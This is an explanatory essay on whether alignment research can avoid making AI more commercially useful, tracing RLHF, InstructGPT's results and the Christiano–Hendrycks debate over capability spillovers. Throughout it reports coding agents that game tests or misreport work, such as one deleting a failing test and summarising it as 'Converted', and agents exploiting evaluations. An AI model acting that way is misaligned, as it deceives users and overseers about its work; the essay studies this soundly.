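# Whether alignment research can be separated from making AI commercially useful

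## The dispute and its terms

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when no one can check. Many alignment researchers fear that powerful AI could escape human control, and some therefore want AI to develop more slowly. But more people will pay for a model that follows instructions and reports honestly. Researchers and funders have argued for years about whether anyone can do alignment research without helping AI companies build and sell stronger systems, and how much it matters if nobody can.

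A small case shows how closely alignment and commercial usefulness are tied. A developer asked a coding agent, an AI model that edits files and runs commands by itself, to update a set of integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The agent failed to convert one of the tests and deleted it. Its working notes mentioned the deletion, but its closing summary listed the integration tests as "Converted". Zhang (2026) found this case among 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, documents cruder tricks by agents that stored the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing the software.

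How common this is depends on what is counted. Zhang counted only flagrant or consequential overselling, and found it in 1.8% of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew 435 work reports from the same dataset and counted any claim that was false or went beyond the agent's own records. They found at least one such claim in 37% of the reports.

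To a customer this is a fault in the product. Yang and colleagues also traced cases in which a user had noticed the problem, and found that fixing it took 4.3 more user messages on average and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's running time. About 40% of users' messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, against 18% in other sessions. These figures leave out cases that no user noticed. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files containing planted defects. Agents missed the defects almost twice as often in runs where they overstated their review as in runs where they went through every file.

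To a safety researcher, an agent that fakes its results is giving its overseer a false picture. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and files the result under "loss of control", alongside its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The reasoning is that small cheats are a warning about settings where more is at stake, as Cawley (2026) put it in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Honesty is also a selling point, and Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a model that "keeps itself honest on long runs". Work that stops an agent from faking its results is therefore both safety work and commercial work.

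### How a text predictor becomes a product

The dispute in its present form goes back to one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called it the central method for adapting leading language models. Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting pretrained model has learned a great deal, but it is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In 2022 OpenAI published its RLHF recipe for InstructGPT, a model whose answers raters preferred to those of a far larger untuned model. The recipe has three steps.

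The first is demonstration. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate those answers. This training alone turns a text predictor into a model that answers requests.

Next, the language model produces several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. Developers then train a separate model, called the reward model, to give each answer a score, r. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

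In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving the language model too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the language model tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

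The reward model learns to predict raters' approval, which is only a stand-in for quality. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The system learned to move the hand into the raters' line of sight to the object, because in the images this looked the same as reaching for it. An agent that deletes a failing test and reports success exploits a similar gap between approval and quality. RLHF can therefore remove misbehaviour that raters see but reward misbehaviour that they miss, which is one reason people disagree about how much it has done for alignment.

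RLHF nevertheless began as alignment research. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, recounts its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He intended it as groundwork for more ambitious schemes, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. After a first project succeeded, a team under Geoffrey Irving extended the method to language models by 2019, and some of the team went on to apply it in production. In a comment on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's later success and estimated its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, a figure Christiano rejected.

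### What counts as capability, usefulness and spillover

General capability is competence that raises performance across most tasks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to judging research by its effect on catastrophic risk, lists accuracy, reasoning and sequential decision-making on typical problems as examples. It distinguishes general capability from good conduct, much as philosophers distinguish intellectual from moral virtues, since an agent can be knowledgeable and quick without being honest or kind.

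Commercial usefulness is what customers will pay for in a system. It depends on general capability, but also on reliability, obedience and reputation. A hospital might well choose a slightly weaker model that indicates when its answers are uncertain over a stronger one that presents guesses as facts.

A spillover is an unintended gain from safety research. A capability spillover, which Hendrycks and Mazeika and many others call a "capabilities externality", is a gain in general capability. A usefulness spillover is a gain in what customers will pay for, with or without a gain in general capability. The alignment tax is the performance, money or time lost by aligning a system. This tax is probably negative when alignment stops an agent from faking its results, since the product improves.

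### Why anyone counts a spillover as a cost

The objection to a side benefit of this kind, which most fields would welcome, is that it could bring powerful AI sooner. People who worry about powerful AI use the word "timelines" for their estimates of how long AI will take to reach a given level of power. Safety researchers have until then to solve their problems, so anything that brings the date closer leaves all of them less time.

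Suppose a project achieves as much for safety as the whole field normally does in two weeks, but its spillover brings powerful AI forward by three days. The field gains a net eleven days' worth of work. If the spillover instead brings powerful AI forward by a month, the field loses more than it gains. This rough calculation treats all days as equal, which they may not be. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. On that view, a day lost shortly before powerful AI arrives matters more than a day lost now. But Christiano does not conclude that researchers should hold RLHF back, because a slowdown now could make later progress faster and more abrupt.

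Capability itself can also be dangerous. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the chance of a model scheming against its developers, and the damage it could do, rise mostly with the model's underlying general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika take the milder view that extra capability has a mixed effect on safety. A more intelligent model may avoid accidents more easily, but it may also do more harm if its aims are bad or someone directs it to bad ends. They are therefore unsure whether a method that improves both a safety score and general capability makes anyone safer.

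Usefulness spillovers also make capability advance sooner, but less directly. Better products bring in revenue and investors, and companies spend the money on computing power and staff. Greenblatt regards the commercial success of AI companies as generally bad for this reason. Each step is open to dispute: how much a given feature adds to sales, how much of the money goes into research, and whether a rival would have added the feature anyway.

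### Two claims about inseparability

People who call alignment "inseparable" from making AI better may mean that nobody can make a system more aligned without making it more generally capable (the capability claim), or without making it easier to sell (the usefulness claim). The two claims are easy to confuse because a more capable model usually sells better, but one can be true while the other is false.

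The coding agent's developer could change only how it reports, so that when it cannot convert a test, it leaves the test in place and tells the user. The agent converts as many tests as before, and its knowledge and reasoning are unchanged, so it would get the same score on a benchmark that counts finished work. But the customer no longer has to discover the missing test and spend a quarter of an hour on repairs, and would pay more for this agent than for the old one. The change makes the agent more aligned and more commercially useful without increasing its general capability.

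*Chasing the Public Score* describes an experiment in which 13 coding agents worked on 34 machine-learning tasks under simulated pressure from a user. The agents exploited the evaluation in 403 of 1,326 runs. In a follow-up test, explicit wording in the prompt against such exploits cut the rate from 100% to 8.3%. Changing a prompt does not change the model itself, so the wording probably did not make the model more capable in general, though it may have affected how well the agent did on the tasks. In the same experiments, stronger models exploited the evaluation more often, so greater capability did not lead to better conduct.

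One example is enough to refute the strict form of the capability claim, but not the looser claim that most alignment work raises general capability in practice. For the looser claim, the kind of work matters. Hendrycks and Mazeika break truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record warrants) and honesty. Improving accuracy raises general capability almost by definition, but improving honesty need not. They are more suspicious of training on people's preferences across a wide range of tasks, as RLHF does, because users prefer smarter models and the training may simply make models smarter.

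The usefulness claim is also uncertain. Customers can reward only what they notice, and Greenblatt doubts that commercial incentives strongly encourage good work on very confusing tasks, such as figuring out how to align AI far more intelligent than people.

The distinction affects what a rule against spillovers would forbid. A rule against only capability spillovers would let a researcher fix the agent's dishonest reports, but one that also covered usefulness spillovers would forbid that fix and nearly every other change that makes a model more obedient or honest in ways a user can see.

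### The main positions

Some argue that empirical alignment research cannot avoid making AI more useful, so a ban on work with that effect would stop nearly all of this research. Christiano warned that the alignment community could end up avoiding any problem whose solution would help make AI useful, and perhaps giving up engineering altogether.

Others favour the zero-spillover standard, the rule that people should do or fund safety research only if it has no spillover or almost none. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend a version, limited to general capability, to researchers who want to be especially cautious. The test is the work's absolute gain, meaning how much it raises capability, regardless of its effect on safety.

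Their main recommendation is to judge research by whether it brings differential progress, meaning that it improves safety more than the ordinary growth of capability would have.

Christiano also makes the empirical claim that incidental gains from safety research are real but make up a small part of AI progress.

TW123, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, would drop the argument over labels and ask whether a piece of research could reduce the risk of AI catastrophe and whether markets, governments or other outside forces already reward it enough. Greenblatt takes a similar view on practical grounds, arguing that safety researchers should concentrate on the tasks that are hardest to check and leave most everyday faults of coding agents to the companies that sell them.

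## The case that alignment work cannot avoid making AI more useful

In January 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer that people were wrong to treat AI capabilities and AI alignment as separate research directions. "They're almost the same thing", he said, and progress on each had helped the other. In the comments on a LessWrong post of his remarks, *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks argued at length about whether safety researchers should avoid making AI more useful.

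Christiano disagreed with Altman's broad claim. He worried most about AI systems that try to cause harm, and for those he thought the relevant question was how safe a system is at a given level of capability. Weak systems were never going to kill anyone, he argued, so replacing them with stronger ones sooner does not help. He granted that smarter systems make fewer blunders, such as crashing a car or starting a war by misreading the situation, but he thought such blunders were a small part of the potential harm. He also accepted the narrower claim that much of the work that makes AI safer also makes it more useful, and he thought it would be a mistake to give up that work to delay AI.

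Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Most empirical alignment research tries to fix failures that AI systems already show.
2. Customers dislike those failures.
3. Fixing them therefore makes the systems more commercially useful.
4. A zero-spillover standard that counts usefulness as a spillover therefore forbids nearly all empirical alignment research.
5. Giving up that research would cost more safety than the resulting delay would buy.
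6. The standard is therefore wrong.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, which weighs the harm of stopping alignment research against the benefit of delaying AI. Someone who thinks that delaying AI matters more than anything else can accept every earlier step and conclude that empirical alignment research ought to stop. Telling them that the ban would forbid nearly everything won't change their mind, because they already favour such a policy. Christiano thought the ban would be a bad trade, and not a close one, because researchers would abandon the realistic approaches to safety and delay the adoption of AI only slightly. Whether the delay would be small depends on facts about AI progress that no argument about the nature of alignment can settle.

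Alignment research usually fixes existing failures, and customers usually dislike those failures, but there are exceptions to both. Some researchers study failures that no product has yet shown, such as a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. Customers cannot object to a failure they never notice, and sometimes they object to the fix, as when a model refuses a request they wanted it to carry out. A ban on alignment research that also makes AI more useful might still allow research in these exceptional cases.

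### Instruction-following and the case of InstructGPT

Getting a model to do what customers ask is the most obvious example of an alignment gain they pay for. A pretrained model may contain all the knowledge a business needs but still be hard to build a product on. Christiano named RLHF as one of the clearest cases of work that helps with both safety and usefulness.

InstructGPT provides quantitative evidence for this claim. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a web page for trying out the models. The contractors wrote demonstrations, or example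 answers, for about 13,000 requests. To train the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Ranking is efficient because one ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. A further 31,000 requests, with no human labels, were used for the reinforcement learning. The effort was tiny by current standards. Developers now often train on millions of demonstrations, many of them synthetic, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers.

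Contractors compared the models' answers to requests from customers whose data had not been used in training. This comes close to measuring commercial usefulness directly, since it shows which model people prefer for the things customers actually ask. The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. When both models were the largest size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. Two of the researchers had also held a contest to find the best introductory text for getting GPT-3 to follow instructions, but GPT-3 still lost 71% of the comparisons with such text added.

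To check whether the model had merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it, Ouyang and colleagues also asked contractors who had produced none of the training data to judge its outputs. These contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had produced the data.

Tuning the largest model, first on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, also took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues, who were an alignment team, concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing in the alignment of existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. Their conclusion is strong evidence that alignment work can spill over into commercial products.

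However, performance on several standard academic tests fell. The scores below are for the largest model, with no worked examples in the prompt, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a passage and reasoning about its numbers (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Answering questions from a passage, or recognising that it has no answer (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
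| Translating French into English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Picking the sensible continuation of a description (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

During reinforcement learning, the researchers also kept training the model to predict some of the ordinary text from its original training. This recovered much of the lost performance, and the last column shows the scores of the resulting model, which they called InstructGPT. With worked examples in the prompt, its deficit on DROP shrank to about two points and its deficit on SQuADv2 disappeared. The researchers also tried a simpler remedy on the smallest model, a stronger penalty for moving away from its starting point. Even at a hundred times the default strength, the penalty did not restore the scores.

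Ouyang and colleagues called these losses an alignment tax, and they feared that a high tax would tempt people to use unaligned models. InstructGPT answered customers' requests better even though it had become worse at several tests of general competence, so it is strong evidence that alignment work raises commercial usefulness and much weaker evidence that it raises general capability. Usefulness rose while some test scores fell because academic tests resemble only a small part of what customers do. Classification and question-answering made up about 18% of the requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. When the researchers instead tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic tasks, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time.

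This reading can be challenged, because Hendrycks counts following clear instructions as a general capability in its own right. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, even though such tasks made up a tiny part of its training data. By his definition, the project had a large capability spillover, regardless of its reading-comprehension scores.

Later models had a smaller alignment tax. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, scored only negligibly lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, than the same underlying model working from a written prompt. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post from the company AE Studio, quotes Anthropic's finding from the same year that RLHF made small models somewhat less capable but improved models with more than about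 10 billion parameters. The post adds that the leading companies adopted RLHF because they could not compete without it, and probably not because they feared a catastrophe.

A reader of that post objected that it lumped together helpfulness and harmlessness, which raters tend to reward at the same time. The reader suspected that rewarding only helpfulness would make the model even more useful, and that the gain from helpfulness therefore hides a loss in usefulness from harmlessness. InstructGPT fits this account. During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful. When told to be biased, the largest InstructGPT model wrote text with an average toxicity score of 0.40, against 0.29 for GPT-3. Customers mainly gained a more obedient model, and obedience is only part of alignment.

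### Robustness, honesty and interpretability

A robust system keeps working properly when its inputs are unusual or when someone is trying to trick it. Hendrycks had offered robustness research as an example of safety work without capability spillovers, since most of it doesn't improve a model's ordinary accuracy. Christiano replied that unreliability is a major obstacle to many uses of machine learning, so any research that makes practical systems more robust also makes products more valuable. Both can be right. For example, an insurer might refuse to let a model settle claims because it makes a serious error on one odd document in a thousand. Fixing that fault would hardly change the model's average accuracy, but it would remove the insurer's reason not to buy the model.

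Christiano limited his claim to work that improves practical systems. A defence that protects only a toy image classifier has no commercial value, but it also does little for safety. The more robustness research improves safety, the more useful it tends to make AI, so a ban would most affect the most successful research.

His case for honesty is similar. He wrote that AI systems that state falsehoods with confidence were a major roadblock to many applications, such as deployment by Google. The interviewer had made the same point to Altman, mentioning that Google had told its employees its system was too imperfect to release and could harm the company's reputation. InstructGPT made progress on this problem too. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only information from the source, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

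That figure measures truthfulness, not honesty. An honest model reports what it believes, and Ouyang and colleagues explained that they could not look inside the model to find out what it believed. Hendrycks uses the distinction between truthfulness and honesty to separate honesty from capability, but it does less to separate honesty from usefulness. A model that sincerely reports a mistaken belief still misleads its user, so honesty alone is less useful to a customer than accuracy. It still has some value, as the case of the coding agent's deleted test showed.

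Christiano made a weaker claim about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. He agreed with Hendrycks that its spillovers are not always large, but thought they are often far from zero, especially when the work gives real insight into what a model is doing. Such insight could help developers fix a model sooner by showing them why it fails. Christiano gave no example of a product that had improved in this way, and this case relies more on expectation than his other three.

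All these arguments rest on Christiano's general view that machine-learning researchers make much of their progress by solving problems that actually exist. If safety researchers work the same way, many of the problems they solve will already matter to people, including some paying customers.

### Why do the useful work first

The argument so far shows only that alignment researchers will find it hard to avoid work that makes AI more useful. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano gives reasons to seek out some of that work.

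When Christiano began working on human feedback, he already expected the simple version to have serious problems. People find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system might act against its overseers too quickly for anyone to correct it. But most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in what would go wrong if it worked. The more elaborate schemes that Christiano hoped would fix the problems he expected also learn from expensive human judgements, so nobody could build them until someone had made the basic version work.

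Building the basic version also helps researchers see the harder problems. It is hard to persuade people to work on a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has implemented RLHF or seen the flaw, especially when they can see plenty of unrelated, mundane misbehaviour. With a working system, researchers can check which of the predicted failures occur. Christiano thinks the safety community has relied too much on weak arguments where it could have run experiments. Such experiments can reveal failures like the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp its object.

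Critics reply that RLHF hides problems because it trains away only the faults that overseers notice. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak overseers whose judgements stronger overseers then check. He also argues that without RLHF, developers would cover up the same faults with other quick fixes, so its absence would not push anyone towards a deeper solution. The first answer mainly helps people who can train models themselves or obtain untuned ones. The second is a guess about how companies would behave, but a plausible one, given how many quick fixes were available.

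Christiano also values the engineering skill that comes from putting ideas into practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky does this because he has too little experience of getting things to work. Some of the rejected plans are hardly more complex than RLHF with AI assistants to help the human raters, and in Christiano's experience people can build complicated systems by taking small steps and correcting mistakes as they go. Such skill would be useful even if the final solution looked nothing like RLHF.

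Finally, later alignment methods build on basic ones. Debate and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the AI systems they are training, both need a reward learned from an expensive overseer, and RLHF provides a way to learn it. Ouyang and colleagues make the same point and mention a project that used RLHF to train models to summarise whole books, where people struggle to check the results directly.

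These reasons are strongest for the first working version of a method. Once every leading company uses RLHF, another small improvement in how pleasantly a chatbot answers reveals few new problems and teaches few new skills. Christiano accepts this. He rejects what he calls a vague association between "RLHF progress" and "alignment progress", and asks for an argument in each case that the research addresses an important failure. The kinds of work he favours include:

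- preventing failures that are too rare or too serious to learn from in deployment
- getting correct answers in fields where human overseers cannot easily judge them
- fixing cases where a model apparently knows what people want and does something else
- building small, controlled examples of the most dangerous behaviour, such as a model that turns on its overseers

He expects continued work on better feedback and robustness to make AI more useful in practice, and he still tentatively thinks it worth doing.

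Christiano objects to improving capabilities on purpose. Some companies have argued that they need to build larger models quickly to study the safety problems of those models. He finds this unpersuasive, though he does not consider the matter settled. He argues that capabilities improve more when that is the aim of the work, and that safety researchers could wait for larger models, because most of the easy discoveries about them will still be there when the models arrive. A rule against all safety work that makes AI more useful, by contrast, would delay some discoveries indefinitely.

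### What a strict ban would forbid

Suppose that a funder refused to support any research whose success would make AI products more valuable. Applied to the main kinds of alignment work under way, the rule would have roughly these effects:

| Kind of work | Why customers would value success | Under a strict ban |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty training | Fewer false claims in answers and work reports | Forbidden |
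| Fixes for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | Agents do the task instead of gaming the tests | Forbidden |
| Interpretability | Developers find and repair faults sooner | Forbidden if it helps to repair products; some basic studies of small models survive |
| Oversight of hard tasks | Better results on work that people cannot easily check | Forbidden |
| Evaluations | Developers learn what to fix, and buyers learn which model to trust | Tests of dangerous abilities mostly survive; tests of reliability do not |
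| Deliberately misaligned test models | Nobody buys the test model, but a cure that works on it could go into products | Building and studying them survives; developing cures does not |
| Theory | None until someone applies it | Survives until someone applies it |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Customers who cannot check an answer may not notice that it has improved, so better oversight of hard tasks might take years to bring commercial benefits. A test for dangerous abilities can also help a company sell to a nervous buyer. But the general pattern does not depend on the debatable cases. Under the ban, researchers could still find and describe problems, but they would have to stop when they might solve one. The claim that the ban would forbid nearly all empirical alignment research is therefore slightly exaggerated, because a fair amount of diagnosis would survive, but it is about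 right for research that changes how deployed models behave.

A funder could soften the rule by ignoring small or unlikely spillovers. Much of the interpretability and evaluation work would then qualify, but the funder would have to decide how much spillover to allow, and would probably allow more for a project that promised more safety. That would mean weighing drawbacks against benefits, as Christiano recommends, and no longer applying a zero-spillover standard.

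Christiano compares holding back useful alignment work to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. The tactic might appeal to someone who only wants lower taxes, but it would probably not reduce the harm that taxes do. Similarly, a ban on useful alignment work might delay AI a little, but in the meantime people would use systems that are worse at doing what they want. The analogy is weaker if the delay is long, since that could leave time for research that the ban allows.

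He also thinks critics object to the wrong step. In the exchange with Hendrycks, he suggested objecting when a company hypes its products to gain an advantage, rather than to the research that makes products workable. His example of good behaviour was Anthropic, which had trained a conversational agent very like ChatGPT well before ChatGPT's release and used it for research without publicity, although a demonstration would have helped it raise money. This is a real alternative to a ban on research, but it depends on the company's restraint. A researcher who publishes a method can't control who puts it into a product, and Anthropic now markets its own models partly by their honesty.

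### What alignment researchers think of such a rule

In spring 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who rated statements on a five-point scale (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). About 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed with the statement "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done," according to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which describes the respondents as grant-funded. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals.

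The respondents also guessed what their colleagues would say. They expected the community to see progress in capabilities and progress in alignment as incompatible, but most members leaned the other way. The taboo against safety research that makes AI more useful may have looked stronger to people in the field than it was.

Nearly all the survey's respondents came from a post on LessWrong and chose to take part, so they may not represent the field. Many also had a stake in the answer, because a strict rule would restrict evaluations and interpretability, the directions they rated most promising. The statement also referred to "some probability" of advancing capabilities. Almost any research has that, so a person could reject the statement and still want to stop projects with large spillovers. And because the statement concerned capabilities, the survey did not measure support for the still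 broader ban on making AI more useful.

Roughly two-thirds of the respondents also supported pausing or slowing AI development. If about 70% rejected the rule, at least a third must have held both views. Berg and colleagues suggest that these researchers may believe capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment research adds little to the pace. They offer this as an interpretation and call for more precise questions, but it matches Christiano's reason for thinking that a ban would cause only a small delay.

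## The case for avoiding gains in general capability

Hendrycks defends a narrower rule than the ban Christiano attacked, which covers anything that makes AI more useful. He set out his rule in 2022, in his guide with Mazeika and in a series of forum posts with Thomas Woodside. Under this rule, safety researchers should measure how a method affects general capability and keep that effect close to zero, but they need not worry much about whether the method helps a company sell its models.

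One argument for avoiding capability gains is that capability research already has plenty of people. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider this obvious, whereas some important safety problems have only a handful of researchers. Someone who leaves one of those problems to make models slightly smarter joins the most crowded part of the field. This is a good reason not to aim for capability gains but a weaker reason to avoid them as a side effect, because if one more researcher barely helps a crowded field, an accidental contribution should barely speed it up either.

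The rest of the case is that greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety. An agent that plans further ahead may avoid steps it cannot undo, but it can also carry out harder projects, including harmful ones. A better understanding of the world helps it foresee accidents but also gives it more power over events. A method that raises only a safety score therefore has a much clearer effect on safety than one that also makes the model smarter.

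Safety scores also tend to rise without any help from safety researchers. Developers invented pretraining mainly to improve performance, but it also made models more robust and better at judging their own uncertainty. A researcher who improves a safety score by making the model smarter may have achieved only what the rest of the field would have done anyway. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* also warns that when AI automates AI research, safety teams may have little computing power and could waste it on goals that amount to maximising intelligence.

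Some researchers reply that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected problems are ready for study now, and that safety researchers can let others build the stronger models. They also reject the idea that the organisation with the purest motives should race ahead, because it probably could not keep a large lead and might reduce risk more by spending the money on safety. But if safety research ever became impossible without gains in capability, Hendrycks and Woodside would be more willing to accept them.

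### How to measure a spillover

Hendrycks concedes that conceptual analysis may fail to separate safety from capability, but he thinks measurement can succeed. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a safety metric, such as the share of deliberately distorted images that a classifier still labels correctly.
2. Choose a correlate of general capability, meaning a score that tends to rise with performance on many other tasks.
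3. Measure both with and without the new method.
4. Compare the gain in safety with the gain that the existing trend among models would predict.

Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point of accuracy goes with half a point on the safety metric. Three invented methods might then give these results:

| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in safety score | Safety gain predicted by the trend | Safety gain beyond the trend |
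|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +4 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Better detector for the same model | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| New training method | +4 | +5 | +2 | +3 |

The larger model only moves along the trend relating safety to capability. The detector and the training method shift that trend by the same amount, but the training method also makes the model more capable. A researcher who wants a better balance between safety and capability could accept either, while the strict rule allows only the detector. A method gets no credit for lowering capability, since developers are less likely to use one that makes their models worse.

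Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the test with anomaly detection. An image classifier trained to recognize a thousand kinds of object will assign one of them to any picture, even a picture of something else. An anomaly detector scores how unusual each image looks, and should flag such pictures so that a person can check them or the system can respond cautiously. One simple detector treats an image as unusual when the classifier has low confidence in its answer.

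The safety metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies the detector catches against the share of normal images it flags by mistake, at every possible cut-off for the score. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal image. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

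Hendrycks favours accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the correlate of general capability because models that do well on ImageNet tend to do well on many other visual tasks. More accurate models also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but the trend line reaches only about 88% AUROC at perfect accuracy. Given one normal and one anomalous image, a detector at that level would rate the normal one as more anomalous about one time in eight. If the scores of normal and anomalous images followed bell curves of equal width, this detector would also flag about half of the normal images when set to catch 95% of the anomalies.

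Better classifiers alone would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. Researchers have to make anomaly detection better than the trend predicts for a given accuracy, and they can do so without a substantial gain in accuracy. Most of them look for a better way to extract an anomaly score from a finished model without retraining it, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

The 88% figure extrapolates from the models of the time, and a new kind of model might not follow the same trend. Image classification is also a favourable case, because researchers broadly agree on how to measure capability there. For language models, whether a method appears to improve general capability can depend on the measure. RLHF lowered several of GPT-3's test scores but improved its instruction-following, which Hendrycks counts as a general capability. A researcher who wanted to show no capability gain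 could report only the measure that showed none. The choice of safety metric also matters, because *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika want to know whether anyone *can* use a method to increase capability, but a comparison on one model shows only whether the method did so in that experiment. Another team might increase capability by combining the method with something else.

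### Truthfulness and what users prefer

Some safety goals include a capability goal. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Hendrycks treats accuracy as a capability because correct beliefs help with almost any task. A model that sought the truth as effectively as possible would be a general research machine, and people would probably use it to build stronger AI. He counts calibration and honesty as safety goals because a model can improve at either without learning anything new about the world.

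Weather forecasts show how calibration differs from accuracy. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing new. A colleague who knows far more about the weather announces 90% on half of the days and 10% on the others. It rains at those rates on each set of days, so the colleague is equally well calibrated.

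The two forecasters get different Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), so lower is better. The uninformed forecaster scores 0.25 and the informed one 0.09, entirely because of the difference in knowledge. Hendrycks therefore advises safety researchers not to use the Brier score as their main measure of calibration. He prefers measures that compare only stated confidence with the success rate.

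Honesty is harder to measure, because researchers need evidence of what the model believes. The coding agent that deleted a test had mentioned the deletion in its notes, so its false summary looks like a failure of honesty. If the agent had lost track of the deletion, the same summary would have been an honest mistake, which is a problem of accuracy. Researchers can also look for a model's beliefs in its internal activity. Hendrycks cites work of this kind by Collin Burns and colleagues as honesty research that does not improve general capabilities, but also notes that developers might use lie detection to get more advanced behaviour by uncovering knowledge that a model does not normally show.

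Training on people's preferences is his main example of a safety goal that predictably improves general capability too, because people prefer smarter models. Someone comparing two summaries will usually choose the one that shows better understanding of the text, so the training rewards comprehension as well as good conduct. Companies already used similar judgements to improve search, advertising and translation. Hendrycks and Woodside add that such preferences are often inconsistent and depend on the situation, so they may be a poor guide in a world that advanced AI has changed.

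Researchers who want to avoid gains in general capability would rather teach models lasting human values, such as wellbeing, friendship, impartiality and keeping promises, because these contain much less information about how to perform tasks. This work could still improve general capability if, for example, researchers build a better general predictor so that a model can judge actions by their consequences. Critics object that ethics is too unsettled for this, and that models should learn what people actually want. The objection has some force, since a model could know a great deal about promises and still misunderstand its user's request.

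### Areas with little spillover

A strict rule would have a serious drawback if it left researchers with nothing worthwhile to do. In one of the 2022 posts, Hendrycks went through a dozen areas of research and explained why he expected little spillover from each.

| Area | Why he expected little spillover | How capability might still rise |
|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness (avoiding more power than necessary) | It restricts the model's options and so tends to lower capability | No route given |
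| Honesty | It leaves out the accuracy part of truthfulness | Lie detectors reveal hidden knowledge |
| Moral decision-making | Models learn values instead of preferences about tasks | Researchers build better predictors to judge consequences |
| Automated moral philosophy | Researchers can apply abilities that models already have | The work improves research ability in general |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | Methods for images rarely improve ordinary accuracy | Text models learn from difficult examples that people write |
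| Anomaly detection | Most methods leave the model unchanged | Retraining could matter, but he expected little general benefit |
| Calibration | Many methods leave accuracy unchanged | Researchers use a metric that mixes in accuracy |
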